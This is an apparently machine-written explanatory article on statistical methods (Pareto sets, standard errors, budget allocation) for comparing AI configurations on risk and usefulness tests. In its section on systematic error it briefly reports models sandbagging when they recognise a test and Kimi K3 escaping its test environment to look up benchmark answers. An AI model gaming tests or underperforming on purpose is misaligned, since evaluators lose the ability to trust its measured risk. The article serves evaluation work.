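# Multi-objective ranking and selection for comparing AI configurations on risk and usefulness

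## Comparing AI configurations on two noisy measures

Multi-objective ranking and selection is a branch of statistics and computer simulation that studies how to choose from a fixed list of candidates when each has two or more measures of performance and every measurement contains random error. Applegate, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-objective Ranking and Selection*, list plant breeding, earthmoving and supply chains among its applications. The same problem arises when an AI developer or an outside evaluator tests several versions of a system for dangerous abilities and usefulness. Often no version is best on both, and more testing costs money.

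### What there is to compare

A configuration is a candidate AI system as its developer would deploy it, including the model with its training, prompt, safeguards and tools. Two configurations can share an underlying model but behave differently. For example, in June 2026 Anthropic, a US AI company, released a new language model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, released only to a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted.

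The system prompt, which is standing text that a model receives before the user's message, can also affect how the model handles harmful requests. Anthropic found that a later model, Claude Opus 5, handled them better on Anthropic's website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system prompt. Developers also compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, and "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards and the training to refuse.

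Safeguards can make a model less useful. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (2026) describes Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity filters as quite sensitive and potentially frustrating for users. It also quotes early data from Anthropic, in which more than 95% of sessions never triggered a fallback and Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions. The loss was therefore limited to a small share of sessions, but an evaluator would still want to know how large it was.

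The list of candidates can get long. In *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits*, Xue, Hong and colleagues (2026) combined nine models with various prompts, length limits and temperatures (which set how random a model's choice of words is) to get 108 configurations. They tested each one on 1,000 school mathematics problems, for 108,000 runs in all. This is feasible when answers are short and a computer can mark them, but much less so when each answer is long and a human expert has to grade it.

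### Dominance and the Pareto set

Suppose each configuration takes a risk test, which counts successes at dangerous tasks, and a usefulness test, which counts successes at legitimate tasks. A good configuration scores low on the first and high on the second. Leaving aside how well such tests capture real danger or value, each configuration has a true success rate on each test. The table gives invented values of these rates for six configurations.

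| Configuration | Risk | Usefulness | Configurations that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.50 | none |
| B | 0.06 | 0.62 | none |
| C | 0.10 | 0.70 | none |
| D | 0.12 | 0.66 | C |
| E | 0.25 | 0.78 | none |
| F | 0.30 | 0.64 | C, D, E |

One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto set consists of the configurations that no other candidate dominates, which here are A, B, C and E. Each configuration in that list is more useful but also riskier than the one before it, and the definition doesn't determine which trade-off is worth making.

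Only C dominates D, by just 0.02 on risk and 0.04 on usefulness. A and B are less useful than D, and E and F are riskier. F is more clearly dominated, because C, D and E are all safer and more useful. C beats F by 0.20 on risk and 0.06 on usefulness.

Definitions of dominance vary slightly between papers. Xue and colleagues count a configuration as dominated only if another is strictly better on every measure. The two definitions give different results only when there are ties, and the table has none.

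### How uncertain a success rate is

Nobody gets to see the true rates. An evaluator sees runs, where a run is one execution of one test item on one configuration and gives one noisy observation: success or failure. The reported score is the average of those observations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible items, which makes the score an estimate of the rate over the whole pool. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is

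SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the success rate and n the number of runs. In practice the evaluator puts the observed rate in place of p. With many runs, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score will contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

Take C's risk score after 200 runs. The standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200), or about 0.021, already slightly more than the gap of 0.02 between C and D. The gap itself is noisier still, because both scores contribute error to it: its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. With 200 runs of each test on each configuration, the figures are these:

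| | C (SE) | D (SE) | Gap | SE of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.10 (0.021) | 0.12 (0.023) | 0.02 | 0.031 |
| Usefulness | 0.70 (0.032) | 0.66 (0.033) | 0.04 | 0.047 |

Both gaps are smaller than their standard errors. Under the usual normal approximation, D will look safer than C in about 26% of evaluations and more useful in about 20%. If the errors on the two tests are independent, C's observed scores will fail to dominate D's in about 40% of evaluations. F will look undominated in only about 1% of evaluations, because it would need to score higher than C and D on usefulness and lower than E on risk.

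Miller recommends reducing the noise by giving both models the same questions and analysing the differences question by question, since models tend to find the same questions hard. If the scores of C and D on individual risk items had a correlation of 0.5, this would reduce the standard error of the risk gap from 0.031 to 0.022 without extra runs, but the error would still be larger than the gap.

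The formula can also be misleading because it assumes independent items, and many tests contain groups of related ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was 1.34 points when the grouping was accounted for and 0.44 when it was not. Running the same item several times creates the same kind of dependence. In the running example, every run of a test on a given configuration uses a new, independent item.

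The right standard error also depends on which accuracy the evaluator wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The simple standard error is valid for the wider population but too large for the fixed benchmark, where the choice of questions is not a source of error. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not across similar questions in general.

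The 1.96 rule, which comes from the central limit theorem (CLT), is less reliable on small tests. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) measured how often various intervals contained the true value and found that on small datasets the standard ones fell short of their stated confidence. Low risk rates contribute to this problem because a small test may record no successes at all. With 50 runs of the risk test, configuration A has a 36% chance of never succeeding. The observed rate and the standard error from the formula would then both be zero, as if the evaluator had proved that A is harmless.

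Many evaluators have no error bars. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that almost none of the tools for running small AI evaluations quantify uncertainty, although proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for confidence intervals.

### Why equal testing wastes runs

The budget is the total number or cost of runs available, and the allocation is the share that each configuration, or each test of each configuration, receives. In the running example, an equal allocation, which is the obvious choice, requires a large budget.

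Suppose the evaluator wants every gap that matters to be at least two standard errors wide. For the risk gap between C and D, that takes about 2,000 risk runs on each. No other verdict in the table needs more than about 500 runs of each test. Running both tests 2,000 times on all six configurations would take 24,000 runs. Running each test 2,000 times on C and D and 500 times on the other four would take 12,000. Equal testing would therefore use half its runs on extra precision for configurations whose status was already clear.

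This calculation uses the true rates, which the evaluator does not know. Practical procedures usually start with the same small number of runs for each configuration, estimate the rates from them, and use those estimates to allocate the next runs. The early estimates may be wrong, so the saving is not guaranteed.

Applegate and colleagues point out that the probability of a wrong answer falls to zero under any scheme that gives every candidate a fixed positive share of a growing budget. Equal allocation is one such scheme, but the probability tends to fall slowly under it. In an early experiment, reported in *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation for Multi-Objective Simulation Models*, Lee, Chew and colleagues (2004) took five simulated designs with three measures each and used the true means to search for the best division of 400 runs. Equal allocation needed 550 runs to reach the same standard.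 In a second test, with 25 designs and no advance knowledge of the means, their adaptive procedure needed about half as many runs as equal allocation.

Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern for language models. On mathematics problems, at the largest budget they tried, equal allocation returned a wrong Pareto set with probability 0.026, compared with 0.004 for their adaptive method. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the probabilities were 0.270 and 0.148. Equal allocation was competitive at the smallest budgets, where noisy early results can misdirect an adaptive method's sampling. The experiment is limited as evidence about risk testing for two reasons. It measured accuracy and speed but not risk, and it tested exact identification on a subset of 14 configurations, chosen in advance, because the full lists contained so many ties and near-ties. An evaluator's real list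 of candidates may include several pairs as close as C and D.

### Where the methods come from

Ranking and selection grew out of dissatisfaction with a standard statistical test. In the 1940s, researchers comparing several grain varieties or drug treatments normally tested whether the means were all equal. In 1949, Edward Paulson asked what a researcher should do after rejecting that hypothesis, since the practical question was which variety or treatment was best. Fu and Henderson (2017), in *History of Seeking Better Solutions, aka Simulation Optimization*, credit Robert Bechhofer (1954) and Shanti Gupta (1956) with the first methods with provable guarantees.

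Bechhofer's method asks the user for δ, the smallest difference worth detecting. It then takes the same number of observations from every candidate and picks the highest average. Hong, Fan and Luo (2021), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, give the required number for each candidate as

n = 2h²σ² / δ², rounded up

where σ² is the variance of a single observation, which the method assumes to be known and the same for all candidates, and h is a constant that grows with the number of candidates and the confidence required. For two configurations, a usefulness difference of 0.04, a variance of 0.22 and 95% confidence, h is 1.645 and n is 745. Halving δ multiplies n by four.

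Field trials took months, so experimenters worked in batches. By the 1990s, computer simulation could produce observations easily and one at a time, which suited procedures that use earlier results to choose what to sample next. One influential family from that decade, optimal computing budget allocation, gives more runs to candidates that are noisy or close to the apparent best. Computer scientists meanwhile developed a parallel literature on "best-arm identification", named after the arms of slot machines. Fu and Henderson regret how little the two communities have learned from each other. Simulation researchers still call a candidate a system, design or alternative, while computer scientists call it an arm. In the case of AI, each candidate is a configuration.

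Nearly all of this work was about finding a single winner on a single measure. In the 1980s a few statisticians tried to extend it to several measures by having the experimenter specify in advance a function that picks the preferred candidate. Yoon and Bekker (2017), in *Single- and Multi-Objective Ranking and Selection Procedures in Simulation*, found that this research then largely ended, probably because it didn't use the Pareto set. Lee and colleagues introduced the Pareto set in their 2004 paper. They argued against combining the measures into one weighted score because the winner depends heavily on the weights, so a different decision-maker, or the same one after a change of mind, might find it inferior.

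Asking for the whole Pareto set makes the statistics harder. The size of the set is usually unknown, and a configuration can be wrongly left out or wrongly included. Whether a configuration belongs in the set also depends as much on its rivals' scores as on its own. If C were withdrawn, D would join the Pareto set even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

Procedures for finding the set address one of two tasks. In a fixed-budget task, the evaluator has a given number of runs and tries to minimize the probability of error. In a fixed-confidence task, which the simulation literature calls fixed-precision, the evaluator chooses an acceptable probability of error and tries to reach it with as few runs as possible.

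## What risk tests and usefulness tests measure

The running example reduces each configuration to one risk rate and one usefulness rate. Published evaluations offer many tests for each axis, and the Pareto set can depend on which ones the evaluator picks.

### Risk tests

A risk test can measure what a system is able or willing to do. Ability tests usually run with safeguards off and count successes at a dangerous task. Willingness tests send the system harmful requests and count how often it helps.

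Hacking suits automated ability tests because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, includes a test on the Firefox browser. Each model receives 50 groups of known crashes and gets five trials per group, or 250 in total, to build a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to do something the browser should prevent. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98.0% of trials, the earlier Mythos 5 in 88.4% and Claude Opus 5 in 52.4%.

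The test also gives half marks for control of the processor's registers, a step short of a full exploit. If those runs count as successes, Mythos 5 scores 90.0% and Opus 5 scores 87.2%, and the gap shrinks from 36 points to less than 3. For the gap to be two standard errors wide, each model would need about 11 independent runs if only full exploits count as successes, and about 1,000 if register control counts too.

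Measured risk also depends on the number of attempts allowed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks. If attempts were independent, configuration A, which succeeds in 2% of single attempts, would have a 9.6% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 64% chance in fifty. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $50 an attempt, a success would cost $2,500 with A and $500 with C. The measure is most relevant when an attacker can keep trying at no risk.

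To measure a model's willingness to help with harm, Anthropic sends it harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and reports the share of responses that did not facilitate the harm. Its grading is deliberately strict. Many responses it marked as failures discouraged drug use but included procedural detail, so the failure rate probably overstates the danger.

A test score applies to the configuration tested, which may differ from the one released to the public. In July 2026 AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with leading US models. TechInformed notes that the US models ran without the system-level safeguards that their public versions have. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits.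 The comparison is informative about ability, but it would overstate the risk of the public versions of the US models.

### Usefulness tests

The most direct usefulness tests count completed tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation, computational biology and formal proof. Other tests count over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Recent Claude models rarely over-refuse. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's test.

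A low over-refusal rate can understate how much safeguards reduce usefulness. Anthropic ran its refusal tests on the model without the classifiers it uses in production, which are separate systems that screen for dangerous requests and block them or send them to another model. The over-refusal rate therefore leaves out any harmless requests that a classifier would have stopped.

Scores from different testers may not be comparable either. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, examined the footnotes to Moonshot's October 2026 launch of that model, the successor to Kimi K3. Moonshot ran its own model at maximum reasoning effort and took its rivals' scores from leaderboards, company documents and its own runs. Differences between scores in a table compiled from such sources may reflect test conditions as well as configurations.

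### Changes that moved both measures

The clearest published example of a trade-off comes from system prompts. Anthropic tested four models without a system prompt and again with the one its website uses. The first two columns show the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmless response, and the last two show over-refusals.

| Model | Harmful, no prompt | Harmful, website prompt | Over-refusal, no prompt | Over-refusal, website prompt |
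|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The website prompt made all four models safer and slightly less useful, so neither version of any model dominates the other. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, each with and without the prompt, make up the observed Pareto set of the table's eight configurations. With the prompt, Fable 5 stays in the set only because its harmful rate is 0.01 points lower than Fable 5.1's. Anthropic gives margins of 0.07 and 0.08 points for those two rates, so the data don't show whether Fable 5.1 dominates Fable 5 when both have the prompt.

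Classifiers can reduce usefulness more. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 has stronger safeguards. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) highlights their scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which were 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, with a standard error of about two points each. If the errors are independent, the gap is about 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. Chance is a less likely explanation given that Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of the hacking safeguards intervened, even though none of the 66 tasks is about hacking.

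One attempt at each of 66 tasks, drawn at random from a larger pool, would give a standard error of about six points. The two-point standard error presumably reflects repeated attempts at the same tasks. If so, it measures the uncertainty in the score on this benchmark, rather than on similar work in general.

On the risk axis, Anthropic gives no hacking scores for Fable 5.1. In the hacking tests, its classifiers consistently fired and passed the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore concludes that Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. An evaluator could use Opus 4.8's scores for Fable 5.1, but only if they assume that the classifiers fire as reliably in use as in the tests.

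Moonshot changed the training data instead. According to Maier, the company found that Kimi got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for completing tasks. For the open release of K3.1 Pro, it removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

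Moonshot then compared the released model with a checkpoint trained without the removal. The tasks were based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its own choosing. The unfiltered checkpoint solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports scores of 33.3% for Kimi K3 and 85.7% for a rival model from DeepSeek.

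All four percentages are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 successes. If there were only 21 tasks, the model succeeded on two fewer after the data was removed, and the 9.5-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points. The effect would still be uncertain if the test had 42 or 63 tasks.

Maier's account of the experiment has no usefulness score for the unfiltered checkpoint, so the removal's effect on usefulness is unknown. Moonshot reports that the released model solved 65.7% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%, which suggests that the model still had strong general coding skills after the removal. Moonshot would have to give both models the same usefulness test to tell whether the released one dominates the unfiltered one or only represents a different trade-off between risk and usefulness.

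*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If the remaining blocks catch the same dangerous requests as before, the new configuration dominates the old one.

### What one observation costs

The price of a run varies widely between tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both models at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written, where a token is a word or part of a word. A 500-token answer to a 500-token question costs about two cents. AISI allows up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a hacking task. An attempt that used them all would cost between $20 and $100 at these prices, before any discount for repeated input.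 Five such attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost $7,000 to $35,000 per configuration. Some tests are also slow. ExploitGym has 869 known software flaws and gives the model two or six hours for each.

Human trials take far more time per observation. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory, where they tried to complete tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They attended 37 sessions on average, so each observation of the main outcome took about 148 hours of a paid participant's time.

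The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). The internet group's rate was 1.4 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 3.8 points. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. At the low rates observed, a study would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

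Partial results gave more information at no extra cost. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

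The trial was not designed to compare configurations. Participants could switch between models from three companies, and new models arrived during the eight weeks. A trial of six separate configurations and a control group, with 76 people in each of the seven groups, would need 532 participants. Evaluators will therefore usually have many cheap observations and few expensive ones. A later section covers how to divide the budget between them.

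### Errors that more runs do not reduce

The standard errors above describe sampling error, which comes from having a limited number of runs. Systematic error is the difference between the true rate and the rate that the test would give after infinitely many runs. If the test's long-run rate is p and its systematic error is b, the average squared error of a score from n independent runs is

b² + p(1 − p) / n

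Only the second term falls as n grows. Suppose C's true risk is 0.13, but its long-run rate in testing is 0.10 because elicitation is weak, meaning that the evaluators' prompts, tools, time and encouragement don't bring out everything the system can do. The systematic error is then −0.03, and the two terms are equal after only 100 runs. After 10,000 runs, the 95% interval would be about 0.094 to 0.106, a narrow range that excludes the true risk.

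This changes the Pareto set. D's risk is 0.12, so C, the only configuration that dominated D, no longer does, and the true set is A, B, C, D and E. With 200 weakly elicited runs of each test on each configuration, noise would put D into the estimated set in about 35% of evaluations. With 2,000 runs, that would happen in about 2.5%, so a larger budget makes the evaluator less likely to get the right answer.

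A systematic error that is the same for every configuration does not affect the comparison. If better elicitation also raised D's risk by 0.03, C would still be safer by 0.02. D joins the set only if better elicitation raises C's risk by at least 0.02 more than it raises D's. The evaluator needs a different kind of run to discover the problem. With about 900 runs of C under each method of elicitation, the difference between 0.10 and 0.13 would be two standard errors. Confirming that D is safer than C by 0.01 would take almost 9,000 well-elicited runs of each.

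Good evidence shows that elicitation affects results, though the size of the effect varies. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, once in the ordinary way and once with a program that told it to keep trying whenever it stopped early. With the program, the average number of steps achieved rose from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16. AISI acknowledges that its limit of 2.5 million tokens understates what the best models can do, but keeps the limit so that results stay comparable over time. A fixed limit is reasonable for following a trend, but it could distort a comparison if some configurations make better use of extra tokens than others. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a case in which additional software removed the published ranking.

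A second source of systematic error is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. It might then behave better than it would in use, or deliberately perform badly (sandbagging). Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 and found no sandbagging, but monitoring can miss behaviour that a model hides well. Anzen Research tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service, with a filter active, and on another company's service without one. It found that features of the set-up, including the framing, each changed its estimates several-fold. Those differences may have causes other than test recognition, and none of these results measures how much recognition changes a risk score.

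Models can also inflate their scores by exploiting a test. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Graders can introduce errors too. In ExploitGym, the same model that wrote an exploit judges whether it used the intended flaw.

Test items may also differ from real use. Hong and colleagues chose models that scored well on biology benchmarks, but the models did little to help novices finish the laboratory work. Experts write most benchmark questions, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

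The trial could instead have underestimated how much AI helps. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. More skilled users might have gained more, although people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells. The models also date from mid-2025. In hacking, an earlier human study by RAND, a US research organisation, had found no statistically significant benefit. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then concluded that AI agents available by April 2026 had put cyberattacks within reach of many more people. An agent carries out the steps itself, so its user no longer needs to know what to ask at each step.

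### Why risk and usefulness often rise together

Many dangerous tasks require the same skills as legitimate ones. A programmer who patches a flaw has to read unfamiliar code, work out why it fails and test a fix, and an attacker needs most of the same abilities. Moonshot's experience fits this explanation, since its models got better at hacking as the company scaled up training across many fields. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that, from K3 to K3.1 Pro, independent scores rose from 41 to 64 on an index of hacking tests and from 44 to 55 on a general index.

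Across the seven models in a NIST comparison, scores on CVE-Bench, a hacking test, have a correlation of 0.88 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test. The correlation is 0.74 for Cybench, another hacking test. These estimates are rough because there are so few models. Under the usual approximation, the 95% interval runs from 0.37 to 0.98 for CVE-Bench and just includes zero for Cybench.

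A positive correlation makes the Pareto set large. To see why, rank n configurations from safest to riskiest, and assume that usefulness is unrelated to risk and that there are no ties. The configuration in position k is undominated only if it is the most useful of the first k, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected size of the Pareto set is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

That gives 2.6 for seven configurations and 5.3 for 108, the number in the experiment by Xue and colleagues. But if every riskier configuration is also more useful, all n belong to the set. In the NIST comparison, with SWE-bench Verified as the usefulness test, the observed set contains six of the seven models when CVE-Bench measures risk and four when Cybench does. In the running example, the set contains four of the six configurations, compared with an average of 2.45 if the measures were unrelated.

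Some models, such as Kimi K3, are clear exceptions to the pattern. NVIDIA lists high general scores for it, including 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 88.3% on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. It achieved full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. NIST found that it reached step 17 of 32 in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. A model this useful for its level of risk can dominate several others and make the Pareto set smaller.

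GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an exception of the opposite kind. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it had the best score on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, at 84.5%, but scored only 42.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, well behind Claude Mythos 5 at 78.0%, so even two hacking tests can rank the same models differently. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. This makes the result depend less on any one test, but it can hide a model's dangerous strength in one kind of attack.

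Among configurations built from the same model, the correlation between risk and usefulness depends on how precisely the safeguards target dangerous requests. If a filter also blocks some legitimate work, the filtered and unfiltered versions both stay in the Pareto set, as with Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. A filter that blocked only dangerous requests would lower risk without reducing usefulness, removing the unfiltered version from the Pareto set.

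## False exclusion, false inclusion and other measures of error

After the runs, the evaluator compares the observed scores and keeps every configuration that no other appears to dominate. This estimated Pareto set may leave out a configuration that belongs to the true set, which is a false exclusion, or include one that another configuration dominates, which is a false inclusion. In the running example, losing A, B, C or E would be a false exclusion, and keeping D or F would be a false inclusion. Misclassification means that at least one of these errors occurs.

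### One rival or all of them

A configuration l appears to dominate a configuration i if its observed scores dominate i's. With P for the true Pareto set, the events are:

False exclusion = ⋃(i in P) ⋃(l ≠ i) { l appears to dominate i }

False inclusion = ⋃(k not in P) ⋂(l ≠ k) { l does not appear to dominate k }

Misclassification = false exclusion ∪ false inclusion

The sign ⋃ means at least one of the events happens, and ⋂ means all of them do. *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation for Multi-Objective Ranking and Selection Under Bernoulli Distribution* (Zhao, Jin and Lee, 2022) uses these formulas for tests in which each run succeeds or fails.

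C is left out of the estimated set if any of its five rivals appears to dominate it. Adding the probabilities that each rival appears to do so gives an upper limit on the chance of losing C, and the limit is usually close when the probabilities are small. D gets in only if none of its five rivals appears to dominate it. These five outcomes are linked because D's own scores enter every comparison. For example, a lucky risk test may make D look safer than both B and C. Multiplying the five probabilities that a rival doesn't appear to dominate D would give the chance of including D only if the outcomes were independent.

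Zhao and colleagues call the total probability analytically intractable and use bounds instead. For a single dominated configuration, the chance of false inclusion is at least the product of the probabilities that each other configuration fails to dominate it in the observed results, and at most the smallest of those probabilities.

*An Introduction to Multiobjective Simulation Optimization* (Hunter, Applegate and colleagues, 2019) reports a simplification by Guy Feldman. To calculate the chance of misclassification, it is enough to count false inclusions and cases where one Pareto configuration appears to dominate another. Suppose a Pareto configuration C is wrongly excluded because a non-Pareto configuration D appears to dominate it. If nothing appears to dominate D, then D is a false inclusion. Otherwise some other configuration appears to dominate D, and therefore C as well. Following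 this chain leads to a member of the estimated set, which is either a false inclusion or a Pareto configuration that appears to dominate C.

### Conflicting names

Many papers label the two errors Type I and Type II, but they disagree about which is which. Zhao and colleagues call false exclusion Type I and false inclusion Type II. Applegate and colleagues attribute the opposite numbering to *Finding the non-dominated Pareto set for multi-objective simulation models* (Lee, Chew and colleagues, 2010). Loo Hay Lee co-wrote both that paper and the one by Zhao and colleagues. However, in *A multiobjective stochastic simulation optimization algorithm*, Rojas Gonzalez, Jalali and Van Nieuwenhuyse interpret the 2010 paper as using Type I for false exclusion.

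The likely cause is ambiguity about which set a definition refers to. In Lee, Chew and Teng (2006), *Integration of Statistical Selection with Search Mechanism for Solving Multiobjective Simulation-Optimization Problems*, a Type I error occurs when a configuration in the selected non-Pareto set is truly undominated, which is a false exclusion. The 2010 paper instead defines its errors on the true sets and judges dominance by observed performance. If Type I still referred to the non-Pareto set, it would describe a truly dominated configuration that looks undominated, which is a false inclusion. Ondes and Hunter (2025), in *Global Multi-Objective Simulation Optimization*, avoid the ambiguity by using the names "false exclusion" and "false inclusion".

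### The example at 200 runs

Take the earlier case of 200 runs of each test on each configuration, with independent errors on the two tests. Let r be a true risk rate and u a true usefulness rate, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Under the normal approximation, the probability that l appears to dominate i is

Φ( (rᵢ − rₗ) / SE of the risk gap ) × Φ( (uₗ − uᵢ) / SE of the usefulness gap )

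For two of the closest pairs, the steps are:

| | Risk gap ÷ SE | Probability | Usefulness gap ÷ SE | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C appears to dominate D | 0.02 ÷ 0.0313 = 0.64 | 0.739 | 0.04 ÷ 0.0466 = 0.86 | 0.805 | 0.594 |
| C appears to dominate B | −0.04 ÷ 0.0271 = −1.48 | 0.070 | 0.08 ÷ 0.0472 = 1.69 | 0.955 | 0.067 |

The verdict in the first row is correct, and the evaluator misses it with probability 0.406. B, which is only slightly less useful than D, also appears to dominate D in about 20% of evaluations. In some of these, C does not appear to dominate D, so D is excluded only because of the mistaken verdict about B. This lowers the chance of falsely including D to about 0.35, which lies between the bounds of 0.325 and 0.406.

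The bounds for F are much less informative. The upper bound is 0.10, the probability that C, its strongest rival, fails to dominate it. The lower bound is about 0.003, the product of the failure probabilities for all its rivals, which treats the failures as independent. The true chance that every rival fails to dominate F is about 0.009, so an evaluator would overstate it by a factor of eleven using the upper bound as an estimate, or understate it by a factor of three using the lower bound.

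The second row of the table is a false exclusion. B is safer than C, but in about 7% of evaluations it looks both riskier and less useful. D and A can also knock B out, which brings its total to about 8%. The same calculation for every configuration gives these error probabilities:

| Configuration | Possible error | Probability at 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | false exclusion | 0.02 |
| B | false exclusion | 0.08 |
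| C | false exclusion | 0.09 |
| D | false inclusion | 0.35 |
| E | false exclusion | 0.04 |
| F | false inclusion | 0.01 |

The chance of misclassification is at least 0.35, the largest entry, and at most 0.59, the sum of all the entries. Quadrupling the runs to 800 per test halves every standard error. C then fails to dominate D with probability 0.14, and the chance of any false exclusion falls below 0.01. With 800 runs per test, D is almost the only source of error, so more runs on A, E or F would reduce the error very little.

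These figures are approximate, especially for A, which has only four expected successes in 200 runs of the risk test.

### Other ways to score a mistake

Misclassification treats every wrong answer alike, which is a harsh standard when the answer is a long list. *Bayesian Anytime Pareto Set Identification for Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (Saerens, Silue and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of a library of 94 million molecules whose true Pareto set had 52 members. In one representative run, the method evaluated about 0.05% of the library and its answer matched the true set apart from two molecules, but the run still counts as a misclassification.

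A less strict measure is the expected number of misclassified configurations, which is the sum of each configuration's probability of being misclassified. In the example it is about 0.59 at 200 runs, with 0.36 from false inclusions and 0.23 from false exclusions. Saerens and colleagues mainly use the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of configurations in both the true and estimated sets divided by the number in either. It is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they share no members. They note that it is rather coarse when the true set has a single member. In that case it can only be 0 or one divided by the size of the estimated set.

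Neither measure accounts for how far apart the configurations are, but hypervolume does. It is the area of all combinations of risk and usefulness that at least one configuration in the set dominates, bounded by a chosen reference point that is worse than every candidate. The lost hypervolume is the area for the true Pareto set minus the area for the estimated set, both calculated from true rates.

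Lee, Chew and Teng (2007), in *Finding the Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Simulation Models by Minimization of Expected Opportunity Cost*, score distance differently. They object that the probability of a correct selection ignores how bad a wrong choice might be. Their opportunity cost for a false inclusion is the sum, across all measures, of the gaps between the configuration and the rival that dominates it by the widest margin. For a false exclusion, it is how much worse the excluded configuration would have to be before another one dominated it.

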